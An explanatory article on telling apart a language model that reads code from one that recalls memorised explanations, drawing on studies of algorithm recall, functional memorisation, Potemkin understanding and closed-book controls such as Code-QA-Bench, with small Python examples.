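# Testing whether a language model reads code or recalls familiar text when it explains it

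## What a good explanation of code can and cannot show

Programmers use large language models to explain code as well as to write it. A clear, correct explanation doesn't prove that the model can read code, because its training data may have contained many explanations of the same code. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on a model to explain code that nobody has written about, such as a company's own billing system.

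A demonstration is a task that someone puts before an audience as evidence of what a model can do, often a single example chosen by hand. A typical one uses merge sort, a method of putting a list in order that most computer science students learn early. The presenter pastes in this version, written in the language Python, and asks for an explanation:

```python
def merge_sort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
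        return items
    middle = len(items) // 2
    left = merge_sort(items[:middle])
    right = merge_sort(items[middle:])
    merged = []
    i = j = 0
    while i < len(left) and j < len(right):
        if left[i] <= right[j]:
            merged.append(left[i])
            i += 1
        else:
            merged.append(right[j])
            j += 1
    return merged + left[i:] + right[j:]
```

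A current model can easily explain a merge sort function. It will correctly describe how the function splits the list into halves, sorts each half by calling itself, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. It will probably add, also correctly, that the running time grows in proportion to n log n for a list of n items, and that the sort is stable, meaning equal items keep their original order.

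A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. The function name `merge_sort` is an identifier, or a name the programmer chose, and so are `left`, `right` and `merged`. Python attaches no meaning to these words, so replacing `merge_sort` with `f` throughout would not change what the program does.

The model could have reached the correct answer by reading, in which case the answer depends on the code in front of it and would change if the code's behaviour changed. It could also have reached it by recall, which means producing an answer from what training stored, whether or not the wording is a copy. Recall needs very little of the code, because the identifier alone is enough to identify the algorithm, and everything in the answer, including the remark about stability, is standard textbook material. Removing the names does not rule out recall. *Combining Static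 Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that language models could still identify most algorithm implementations when the names did not reveal the algorithm, so a model could recognise the structure of merge sort and recite the rest.

A textbook merge sort also hides the difference between the code's intent, which is what it appears meant to do, and its behaviour when it runs. The two agree, so an explanation that covers only the intent is also right about the behaviour. They differ once someone makes a mistake or a deliberate change. If the comparison of `left[i]` and `right[j]` uses `>=` instead of `<=`, the function sorts from largest to smallest, though its name and layout still suggest an ascending sort.

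### Where the stored explanations come from

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text that includes both prose and source code. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Much of the code comes from public repositories, each of which contains all the files of one software project and their history.

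General-purpose models train on a lot of code. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists the share of code in the first stage of training for three open models: 12.0% for SmolLM3, 7.1% for OLMo 3 and 6.1% for Marin. Specialised models get far more. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains trained its coding model Mellum 2 on about 10.6 trillion tokens, with the share of code rising from 23% to 42% and then to 59%. JetBrains trained the model on the raw code three times and repeated a small collection of algorithmic solutions in every phase. The mixture also included summaries of code, question-and-answer sets and synthetic "educational explanations", so the model was trained on explanations of code as well as on code.

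Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) note in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* that standard implementations of well-known algorithms appear across thousands of open-source repositories, and almost certainly in the training data of all 15 models they tested. Textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers also explain these algorithms in prose. Exposure means how much text about a piece of code or a concept was probably in the training data. Outsiders can usually only estimate it, because developers rarely publish enough detail for them to count.

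Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, measured how far some models rely on this stored knowledge by trying to suppress it. They used three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and 20 famous algorithms. For each algorithm, they trained the model to stop disclosing what it had stored, then gave it a programming problem that called for that algorithm. Before the suppression, the two models that write out their reasoning before answering solved almost all the problems. Afterwards, there were 9 algorithms that none of the three models recovered even once without hints. Step-by-step hints raised the average success rate of one model, Gemma-4-12B, from 35.2% to 73.2%, so the procedure had not simply destroyed its ability to program. These are small models, and their task was to write an algorithm, not to explain one they were shown.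 The result therefore leaves open whether a leading model reads code, but it makes recall a serious possibility wherever the code is famous.

### How much a success should change the odds

If both accounts predict a good explanation of merge sort, the good explanation cannot do much to decide between them. Probability theory puts a number on "not much". Take the odds, before the demonstration, that the model reads, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a success is under each account:

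odds after = odds before × P(success if the model reads) ÷ P(success if it only recalls)

In this hypothetical example, an observer starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be reading code or only recalling familiar text. A model that reads would explain the standard code correctly 95% of the time, and one that only recalls would do so 90% of the time. A correct explanation is therefore about 1.06 times as likely from a model that reads (0.95 ÷ 0.90), and it raises the probability of reading from 50% to 51%. If the presenter instead picks a task that the reading model still passes 95% of the time but the recalling model passes only 10% of the time, the ratio becomes 9.5, and a success raises the probability to 90%.

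| Task | Reader passes | Recaller passes | Probability of reading after a success | Probability of reading after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard merge sort | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Task that memory rarely covers | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

The strength of the evidence therefore depends mainly on the choice of task. The polish of the answer adds almost nothing, since a model is about as likely to produce a fluent, well-organised explanation from stored text as from careful reading. Testing more familiar examples also helps little. On these figures, it would take about 42 independent successes on standard algorithms to match one success on the unfamiliar task, and the results would not be independent, because a model with high exposure to merge sort also has high exposure to binary search and hash tables.

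The task has to be easy for a system that follows the code and hard for one that does not. Difficulty alone is not enough. If a model that reads the code passes 12% of the time and one that recalls familiar text passes 10% of the time, a success raises the probability that the model is reading from 50% to only 55%.

The strength of the evidence then depends on the recaller's pass rate, which is also the figure a hopeful presenter is most likely to guess wrong. A closed-book control, which asks the same question without showing the code, estimates this rate. For famous algorithms, it may well be lower than 90%. Maveli and colleagues asked models of 7 to 34 billion parameters to write named algorithms from memory in seven programming languages, and only 41.2% of the programs gave the right output. The pass rate for explanations could be higher, because a prose description can leave out details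 that a program must get right to run.

Early research on generated explanations paid more attention to the quality of the explanations than to the choice of code. In *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations* (2023), Oli, Banjade and colleagues produced 3,510 explanations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, varying the prompt, the programming language and other settings. Their five programs were typical of introductory courses. They averaged numbers, found the area of a circle, moved a point, generated a bingo board, and performed a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Two graduate students rated a sample of 200 explanations and judged 93% correct, 82% complete and 58% concise. Sarsa and colleagues, who also used common teaching exercises, had earlier found 67% of explanations correct.

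Those were good scores for 2023, and useful to a teacher deciding whether to give the explanations to students. They are weak evidence of reading, because a model that only recalled familiar text would also do well on these five programs. Oli and colleagues identified this problem as data contamination (test material that is also in the training data) and left it for later work. But they also rated specificity, which is relevant here because it measures whether an explanation dealt with the particular code and not only the underlying algorithm. Specificity averaged 77%. Explanations of the averaging program were correct 96% of the time and specific 100% of the time. Explanations of binary search, the one famous algorithm in the set, were also correct 96% of the time but specific only 66% of the time, the lowest of the five. Recall would produce that pattern, but five programs provide only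 a hint, and binary search also gives any explainer more general theory to discuss.

### What "understanding" could mean

People who watch a demonstration usually want to conclude that the model understands the code. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) define understanding of an algorithm by what a person or system can do with it, and sort these abilities into five levels. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by repeated division with remainder.

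| Level | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the right result on simple inputs | Compute GCD(24, 15) |
| 2 | Give the steps as well | Compute GCD(462, 948), showing each step |
| 3 | State the whole procedure | Write a function for the GCD of any two integers |
| 4 | Find an input with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Find the x below 55 for which GCD(55, x) takes the most steps |
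| 5 | Reason about changes to the algorithm or its inputs | Does GCD(2x, y) always take more divisions than GCD(x, y) when x > y? |

Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels. The merge sort demonstration is at level 4 because it requires an explanation. Only level 5 involves a change that the answer has to reflect.

Students and three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, answered questions at every level about Euclid's algorithm and the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the greatest flow through a network. Scores among the 23 students in the analysis fell steadily from level 1 to level 5, which supports the ordering of the levels. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students overall but fell behind them at level 5. One question asked for a network in which Ford–Fulkerson finds exactly six augmenting flows (additional routes for the flow). Six of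 nine students described six parallel paths, and the other three did not try. None of the models' networks needed six. Those models are old, so their failures are a poor guide to current ones. The question is still good, because the answer is obvious to anyone who can picture the algorithm at work and is not a stock textbook fact.

Other questions on the scale are easier to answer from memory. The x that makes GCD(55, x) slowest is 34, because 34 and 55 are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, the standard textbook example of slow inputs for Euclid's algorithm. A model with enough exposure could recite both this answer and the reason such pairs are slow, which is the subject of another level 5 question. The question about GCD(2x, y) is less familiar, but a small case shows that the answer is no, since GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions and GCD(6, 2) takes one.

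To the objection that the models were exploiting stored patterns, Reid and Vempala reply that their calculation questions used random values, so the exact questions were almost certainly new, and that one can judge how useful a representation is without knowing where it came from. The point about random values is fair for computing a GCD, but it does not apply to the explanation questions, which a model could answer from the same stored lesson however they are worded. The origin of an ability also matters to someone who wants to know whether it will extend to code that no training document describes.

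Some researchers doubt that learning from text could produce understanding at all. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) separate form, the observable marks or text, from meaning, which relates the form to something outside language. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They then imagine a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. They agree that the request is unfair and say that this is the point, because the bare text contains no information about how to run the code, and more text of the same kind would not add any.

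Bender and Koller acknowledge that many real Java projects include unit tests, short pieces of code that state what output a given input should produce. They accept that a learner could get meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Current training also differs from their scenario in a way that favours the models. Kojic and colleagues, for instance, finished training Mellum 2 with reinforcement learning on executable coding tasks, where the reward depends on a checkable result and so ties the text directly to behaviour.

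In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested whether next-token prediction alone can teach a model anything about what programs do. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Before each program came five pairs of grids showing the world before and after a run, but the training text never showed the steps in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of the test cases.

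Jin and Rinard then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step of the program. The most powerful probe averaged 82.3% accuracy across those features. Since a probe might compute the answer from a stored list of commands, they added a control. They changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example, recomputed every step under the new rules, and trained new probes on the same internal activity. If that activity held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, accuracy fell to 76.1% for the most powerful type and from 79.1% to 66.7% for a simpler type.

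Jin and Rinard also checked for recall. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never showed a robot's state after only one to five commands. The probes still recovered those states. But Jin and Rinard also found signs of recall, most clearly for the robot's direction, which is simple to compute, and concluded that the model partly computed the states and partly recalled them.

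The robot-language result is good evidence against the claim that predicting text can never lead a model to represent a program's behaviour. It does not refute the Java thought experiment, because the training text included inputs and outputs, and the programs had no loops or conditions. It also does not show how a commercial model arrived at its explanation of a particular merge sort.

If retrieval and inference can coexist in a single small model, it makes more sense to test individual answers than to classify the whole model. A practical test is to change the code and check whether the explanation changes to match. This requires no theory of meaning and no access to the model's internals. It also ignores style, so even an excellent explanation of ordinary merge sort fails if the code no longer works that way. The test is only informative if the model could not have memorised an explanation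 of the changed code. Descending merge sorts are common in tutorials, so a model given the `>=` version could repeat a tutorial's explanation of it.

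## Forms of recall, from copied text to concepts defined but not applied

A presenter who suspects that a model is repeating a tutorial might search the web for sentences from its explanation. If the search finds no matches, the model probably didn't copy a published explanation word for word, but it could still have recalled one. A model can paraphrase a remembered explanation of merge sort, just as students often put memorised textbook material into their own words.

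### Reciting, retrieving and synthesising

Maveli and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can write a well-known program, using the example of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. The algorithm keeps a provisional distance for each point, repeatedly picks the nearest unprocessed point, and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to its neighbours.

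A model recites Dijkstra's algorithm if it repeats, almost token for token, one implementation from its training data. Recitation fails when the request is for a version the model has not stored, such as one in another programming language. A model retrieves the algorithm if it rebuilds a program from stored knowledge of how the method works. The program may look like nothing in the training data, but retrieval becomes less reliable as the language or input format becomes less common. A model synthesises the algorithm if it works out the method from a statement of the problem, as Dijkstra did. Synthesis can fail when the problem is new.

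A model explaining code might recite a paragraph from a textbook, retrieve the textbook's account and restate it in new words, or read the code and work out what it does. Reciting and retrieving are both recall, but a search for copied sentences can detect only reciting.

To measure retrieval, Maveli and colleagues built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) called AlgoREval. They turned 77 well-documented algorithms into 599 problems by varying the programming language and, for algorithms that work on networks, the input format. Each prompt named the algorithm and specified the language, the form of the function and one test case, but did not describe the algorithm or include code for it. A program passed if it printed exactly the expected output.

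The pass rate of 41.2% mentioned earlier is the average for the 13 open models. Maveli and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which did better and raise the average for all 15 to 45.5%. Individual scores ran from 12.9% for CodeLlama-34B to 88.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. In Python and JavaScript, the most common failure was a program that ran normally but printed a wrong answer.

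Scores also depended on how the prompt presented the network. A program can store a network as a list of connections or as a grid with one entry for every pair of points. Here is the same three-point network in both formats, where `inf` means that there is no direct connection:

```python
edge_list = [(0, 1, 4), (1, 2, 2)]

matrix = [[inf, 4,   inf],
          [4,   inf, 2  ],
          [inf, 2,   inf]]
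```

Pass rates for the same model and algorithm fell by more than 10 percentage points when the input changed from a list to a matrix. A programmer who understands the algorithm would only need to change how the program looks up a point's neighbours. Retrieval would produce such a drop, since some formats are more common than others in published code.

A model can therefore recall even a famous algorithm incorrectly. The open models are small, and several date from 2023 or 2024, so leading models may recall the same algorithms far more reliably. But the result still matters for judging a demonstration, because it means that a small slip in an explanation doesn't show that the model worked things out for itself.

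Maveli and colleagues also looked for signs of recitation by comparing 2,625 pairs of programs that different models had written for the same problems. No two programs were identical, and their average text similarity was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, 80% of pairs used the same underlying method. They take this to mean that the models retrieved the algorithms rather than recited them. The evidence is suggestive, but they compared the models' programs with each other and not with the training data. Two models that had each copied a different web page would also produce different programs.

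Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a model can follow the description in its prompt. They described the required behaviour of six less famous algorithms and gave each the right name, a wrong or invented name, or no name. With a correct description, gpt-oss-20B wrote a correct program 85% to 92% of the time, whatever the name. Then they kept the right name but changed a decision rule in the description. Only 13% of the programs still behaved like the real algorithm, and after more severe changes none did. If the model had ignored the description and recalled the named algorithm, its programs would have kept behaving like the real one.

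This is encouraging for gpt-oss-20B, but less decisive than it looks. Maveli and colleagues checked the programs against the real algorithm, so a low score shows only that the model departed from it, whether because it followed the altered instructions correctly or because they confused it. Transitive reduction, which removes redundant links from a network, was an exception to the trend. After the milder change, 75% of its programs still matched the real algorithm, which accounts for nearly all of the 13% average.

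### Remembering what a function does without its text

Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that a model's output alone is not enough to fully separate retrieval from synthesis. Comparing the model with one that has not seen the code helps. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared a target model trained on a particular set of functions with a reference model that was as similar as possible but had not trained on that set. For their largest experiment, they used two saved versions of the open model OLMo 3, from before and after a late stage of training.

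Both versions received the opening line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, along with some of the code that came before it. They then had to write the rest. An AI agent devised about ten test inputs for each original function, ran the original and both models' versions on them, and compared everything the functions did, including any errors they raised and any files they wrote. Meeus and colleagues say that the target model has functionally memorised a function when three conditions hold:

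- The target's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- The target's version shares little text with the original. Its score is below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short sequences of words two texts have in common.
- The reference model's version behaves like the original on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

The last condition is needed because a model can sometimes produce the right code without having seen it. On one set of Python functions, for example, the target model completed 1.6% almost word for word, but the reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the target but not by the reference.

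Across five programming languages, the four target models reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions almost word for word when the reference model did not, and functionally memorised between 0.3% and 3.4%. The largest model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, had the highest rates, on functions in C and Rust.

One of the C functions takes a credit card number and returns the brand, based on the leading digits. The target's version shared almost no text with the original (its BLEU score was 0.01), so a plagiarism checker would not have flagged it, but it behaved the same way on nine of the ten inputs. The reference model's version did not match the original's behavior on any of them.

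The credit card example shows how a model can reproduce a function's behaviour without reproducing its text, but it is weaker evidence that the model remembered this particular function. The leading digits of each card brand are public knowledge, and the target could have learned them from other documents in its extra training. A function that calculates sales commission is harder to explain this way. Its opening line mentions only a city and a sales volume, yet the target wrote four commission rates each for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, and eleven of the twelve matched the original. The target organised the code differently, but its version gave the same output as the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model wrote made-up flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

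Even so, the commission rates could have come from more than one file. Meeus and colleagues found that the training data also contained close relatives of this function, which expressed similar logic in various ways. More generally, the Python functions whose behaviour OLMo 3 reproduced in different words had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning but fewer than one in wording. Functions that it did not reproduce had an average of 14 near-duplicates in meaning. Seeing the same logic in many different wordings, as happens with a famous algorithm, seems to teach a model the logic rather than any one version of the text.

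The low overall rates do not apply to famous code, because Meeus and colleagues used a language model to pick out functions with logic specific to a product or company, and told it to reject textbook algorithms and tutorial code. The rates are also approximate. The target model's extra training included much more than the functions under study, so some of its successes could reflect better programming in general. But the reference model's earlier training included some of the same code, which would hide some cases of recall.

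These results are a serious problem for copy detectors, which compare text. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution tests flagged for the largest model. Of the functions that text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original. In one example, the target reproduced a request to the book site Goodreads almost exactly, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but used a variable where the original had a fixed access key, so the two versions behaved differently on every test.

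Meeus and colleagues also looked for a faster substitute for running the code, since their agent needed two to five minutes per function. The best was a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-matching functions, it found 68% of the matching ones, while measures of shared text found 26% to 29%.

All of these experiments involved writing code rather than explaining it. But a model that can rebuild a function's behaviour from its opening line could also describe that behaviour without reading the rest. Recall would also be harder to detect in an explanation, because nobody can run prose to see whether it matches a stored explanation. The absence of copied sentences is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation did not come from memory.

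### Matching text that the model could have guessed

Conversely, a model may reproduce a passage from its training data without having stored it. Researchers often count a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, point out that some passages are predictable enough for a model to pass this test by continuing a pattern. One of their examples is drawing code in which each line draws an arrow from one numbered point to another. The numbers go up by one each time, so a model can predict the next line from the few before it.

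Dentan and colleagues studied passages that Pythia, a family of open models, could reproduce. They labelled a passage a guess if it followed a repeating or counting pattern, or if about half or more of its second part overlapped with the first, and recall otherwise. One recalled passage, from a news article, appeared 783 times in the training data, while the drawing code appeared only twice.

To check whether this division reflects a real difference inside the models, they trained small classifiers on the models' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The classifiers distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of at least 89.0% for each group. The figure for an older four-way scheme was 64.7%. The models relied more on their early layers for guessed passages and on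 their late layers for recalled ones.

Dentan and colleagues call the guessed share significant but give no figure, and they studied only Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their point applies especially to code, which has strict syntax and a lot of repetition. If a model completes a list of imports or a run of near-identical assignments exactly as in a public repository, the match is weak evidence that the model stored that file. The matching commission rates are much stronger evidence, because nothing in the prompt would lead a model to guess them.

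Continuing a visible pattern depends on the text in the prompt, so it is not recall. But a model can do it without understanding what the code does when it runs. If a model could pass a test this way, passing would not be evidence of reading either.

### Concepts defined but not applied

A model may also recall the definition of a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind the façades. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that does not rhyme, and it correctly answers no when asked whether the word rhymes.

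Their argument starts with human exams. An exam can cover only a tiny part of a concept, but this is usually enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues define this formally by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f\** as the one correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their *f* matches *f\** everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* matches *f\** on the keystone set but differs somewhere else, and each case where it differs is a potemkin.

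In their main experiment, the keystone was a single question that asked for a definition. They put it to seven models for each of 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts in three kinds of task. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

potemkin rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers, for correctly defined concepts

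Classification questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on these questions, so a rate of 1 is equivalent to guessing.

| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate | Range across models | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | about 27.5% |
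| Generate | Produce an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

The classification rate of 0.55 means that the models made just over half as many mistakes as they would have made by guessing. They got more than a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong, not 55%, but that is still a poor result for models that had just defined the concepts correctly.

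The 32 concepts comprised twelve literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and eleven psychological biases, and none came from programming. Results varied between these fields, which is a reason not to assume the overall rates apply to code. When asked to generate examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on every game theory concept, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on none of the psychological biases. Some game theory tasks also had demanding numerical conditions, such as a game whose equilibrium required given probabilities, so a model could understand what an equilibrium is and still fail because of an arithmetic error.

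*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes the idea of a keystone itself. It argues that students also memorise definitions and standard problems, and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it fails in the same way some students do.

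Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a simulation in which a model passed the keystone only if it also answered several classification questions correctly. Its performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. But the test was strict, because the model had to answer all ten correctly to count as understanding the concept. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

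They also had no human scores to compare with the models' results. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, and support this with selected examples. The evidence that the models fail in ways people do not is therefore weaker than the evidence for a gap between defining and applying concepts. The gap is what matters to someone judging a demonstration. Whether or not students share the problem, a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could apply the concept.

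The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far more capable, so the rates should not be taken as estimates for them. A second experiment gives some idea of what might have changed. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. They scored the disagreements from 0 (none) to 1 (as many as guessing would produce). GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03.

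Explicit reasoning may therefore help a model apply a concept consistently, though Gemini 2.0 Flash also did well, with 0.09. A consistent model can still apply concepts incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, but its potemkin rates in the main experiment were 0.47 for classifying, 0.39 for generating and 0.52 for editing.

Studies of programming concepts point in a similar direction, but none repeats the Potemkin test, which checks whether a model can apply a concept it has just defined. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested ten models, all now old, on four concepts. They concluded that the models lacked understanding of concepts such as control flow (the order in which a program's instructions run) and data flow (how values pass from one part of a program to another).

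A model that can produce a textbook definition on request may still not recognise a correct one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that six models were much better at spotting mistakes in definitions than at confirming that a definition was correct. They sometimes rejected a good definition because it lacked a requirement they had made up.

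*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) compares explaining and doing more directly. Nine models explained concepts in programming language design and also wrote code for the course. Their explanations appeared to earn better results overall than their code, mainly because far fewer of the explanations were impossible to grade. This fits the Potemkin findings but is weak support for them, since the two sets of questions were also not matched concept by concept.

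It would not be hard to build a programming version of the Potemkin test. Stability, the property of merge sort that keeps equal items in their original order, is a convenient concept. A tester could first ask for a definition. The tester could then show the model the earlier `merge_sort` function with one change, so that it compares `left[i]` and `right[j]` using `<` instead of `<=`, and set three tasks:

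- Classify: decide whether the changed function is stable. It is not, because when two items are equal it now takes the one from the right half first.
- Generate: give an input that reveals the problem. One answer is `[1, 1.0]`, since Python treats the two numbers as equal but displays them differently. The original function returns `[1, 1.0]`, and the changed one returns `[1.0, 1]`.
- Edit: make the function stable again by changing as little as possible.

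A model that defined stability correctly and then called the changed function stable would show that it had not applied the definition to the code. A correct answer would be less informative, because many merge sort tutorials warn about this comparison, and the model could have learned the answer along with the definition.

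## Testing what the model knows before it sees the code

To run a closed-book control, the tester asks each question twice, in separate conversations, once with the code and once without, and grades both answers in the same way. The model must have no web search or file access during the closed-book run. It also helps to ask for a best guess, because a model that declines to answer scores nothing even on material it knows well. Subtracting one score from the other gives the reading gain:

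reading gain = score with the code shown − closed-book score

For the `merge_sort` function in the first example, the reading gain depends heavily on the question. A model can say that merge sort takes time proportional to n log n without seeing the code, so a question about running time has a reading gain of about zero. A better question is whether changing the list that the function returns would also change the original list. It would for a one-item list, because the line `return items` returns the original list itself, but not for a longer list, because the function then builds a new one. Other versions of merge sort copy the list first or sort it in place, so general knowledge of the algorithm isn't enough to answer the question.

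A question with a high closed-book score is a poor choice for a demonstration. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the model gets 0.95 without the code, the reading gain cannot exceed 0.05, so a gain near zero doesn't show that the model read the code poorly. The presenter needs a different question or different code.

The closed-book score may underestimate how much a model can recall. When shown the code, the model might recognise the project from its identifiers and recall an explanation that the question alone did not prompt. Subtracting the closed-book score would then leave that recall counted as reading.

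### Ten famous projects with and without their code

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, ran this control on four leading models. They used ten well-known Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the testing tool pytest. All ten come from SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models try to fix real bugs in public software. Each model answered every question under three conditions:

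- Closed-book: the model received only the question.
- Code-only: it could also explore the project's code, but without any documentation.
- Documented: it could explore the complete project.

In the last two conditions, the model could list folders, read files and search the code, for up to 60 turns. To produce the code-only version, Zhang and colleagues deleted the README files and documentation folders. They also removed all comments and docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers put at the start of a file, class or function. Here is the effect on a made-up function:

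```python
# Before
def late_fee(days, balance):
    """Charge 2% a month after a 10-day grace period."""
    # A month is always 30 days here.
    months = max(0, days - 10) // 30
    return balance * 0.02 * months

# After
def late_fee(days, balance):
    months = max(0, days - 10) // 30
    return balance * 0.02 * months
```

The function still works as before, and its name still gives away its purpose.

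Zhang and colleagues wrote the answers before the questions, in an automated process with four steps:

1. A program picked a passage of documentation to serve as the topic.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, with the same search tools, read the relevant code and wrote a reference answer. The answer had to cite at least three pieces of evidence from the code and include facts that were not in the passage.
3. A model compared the answer with the documentation and dropped it if the two clearly conflicted. Another check deleted any claim that the stripped code could not confirm.
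4. Claude then wrote a short question to fit the answer, with a list of key points for grading.

If the question is written first, general knowledge may be enough to answer it. Starting from facts in the code makes this less likely. One question written this way is how pytest handles errors while it cleans up after a test. A good answer has to include the facts that pytest runs every cleanup step even if some fail, starts with the most recently added step, and combines the errors into a group in reverse order.

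GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity, where specificity meant referring to particular files, functions or classes. The three marks combine into a score from 0 to 1:

score = (accuracy + completeness + specificity) ÷ 15

This process produced 528 questions that a model should be able to answer from the code alone.

| Model | Closed-book | Code-only | Reading gain | Documented |
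|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.331 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.450 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.359 | 0.882 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.290 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.357 | 0.864 |

DeepSeek and Claude scored almost the same with the code, but Claude knew more before seeing it, a difference that the code-only scores don't show. Restoring the documentation changed little, as it should for questions that the code can answer.

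Each answer could earn partial marks, so a mean of 0.500 does not mean that the models got half the questions right. The share of answers that scored 0.70 or more is easier to interpret. Depending on the model, it was 3% to 13% for closed-book answers and 85% to 99% for answers with the code. If 0.70 counts as a pass, even the least favourable pair of figures, 85% and 13%, makes a pass about 6.5 times as likely with the code as without it. In the earlier calculation of odds, that ratio would raise the probability that the model read the code from 50% to 87%. So a detailed question can provide fairly good evidence even when the project is famous, provided that the code did not simply act as a reminder.

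Zhang and colleagues also wrote 100 questions whose answers depend partly on documentation. On these, the mean rose from 0.629 closed-book to 0.860 with the stripped code, and to 0.931 with the documentation restored. The first gain, 0.231, is the "+0.23" in the paper's abstract. The gain on the 528 code questions was larger, at 0.357. The models knew more about the documentation questions in advance, probably because manuals and tutorials repeat that material far more often than they describe how a function works internally.

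Scores also varied with the type of question. Among the 528, questions that began with "why" had the highest closed-book score, 0.536, while "what", "where" and "how" questions scored between 0.479 and 0.500. "Why" questions also had the lowest score with the code, so their reading gain was only 0.301, compared with 0.369 to 0.384 for the others. For example, people have publicly explained many times why Django delays a database query until a program needs the results, and a model can repeat their reasons.

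### Naming files and functions without having read them

Naming the exact file and function in an explanation is weak evidence that a model explored the code, though it tends to impress audiences. Zhang and colleagues included specificity in their grading because they regarded such references as the main evidence of exploration. But in their own closed-book test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.05 out of 5 for specificity and only 3.05 for accuracy on the 100 documentation questions, without seeing any files.

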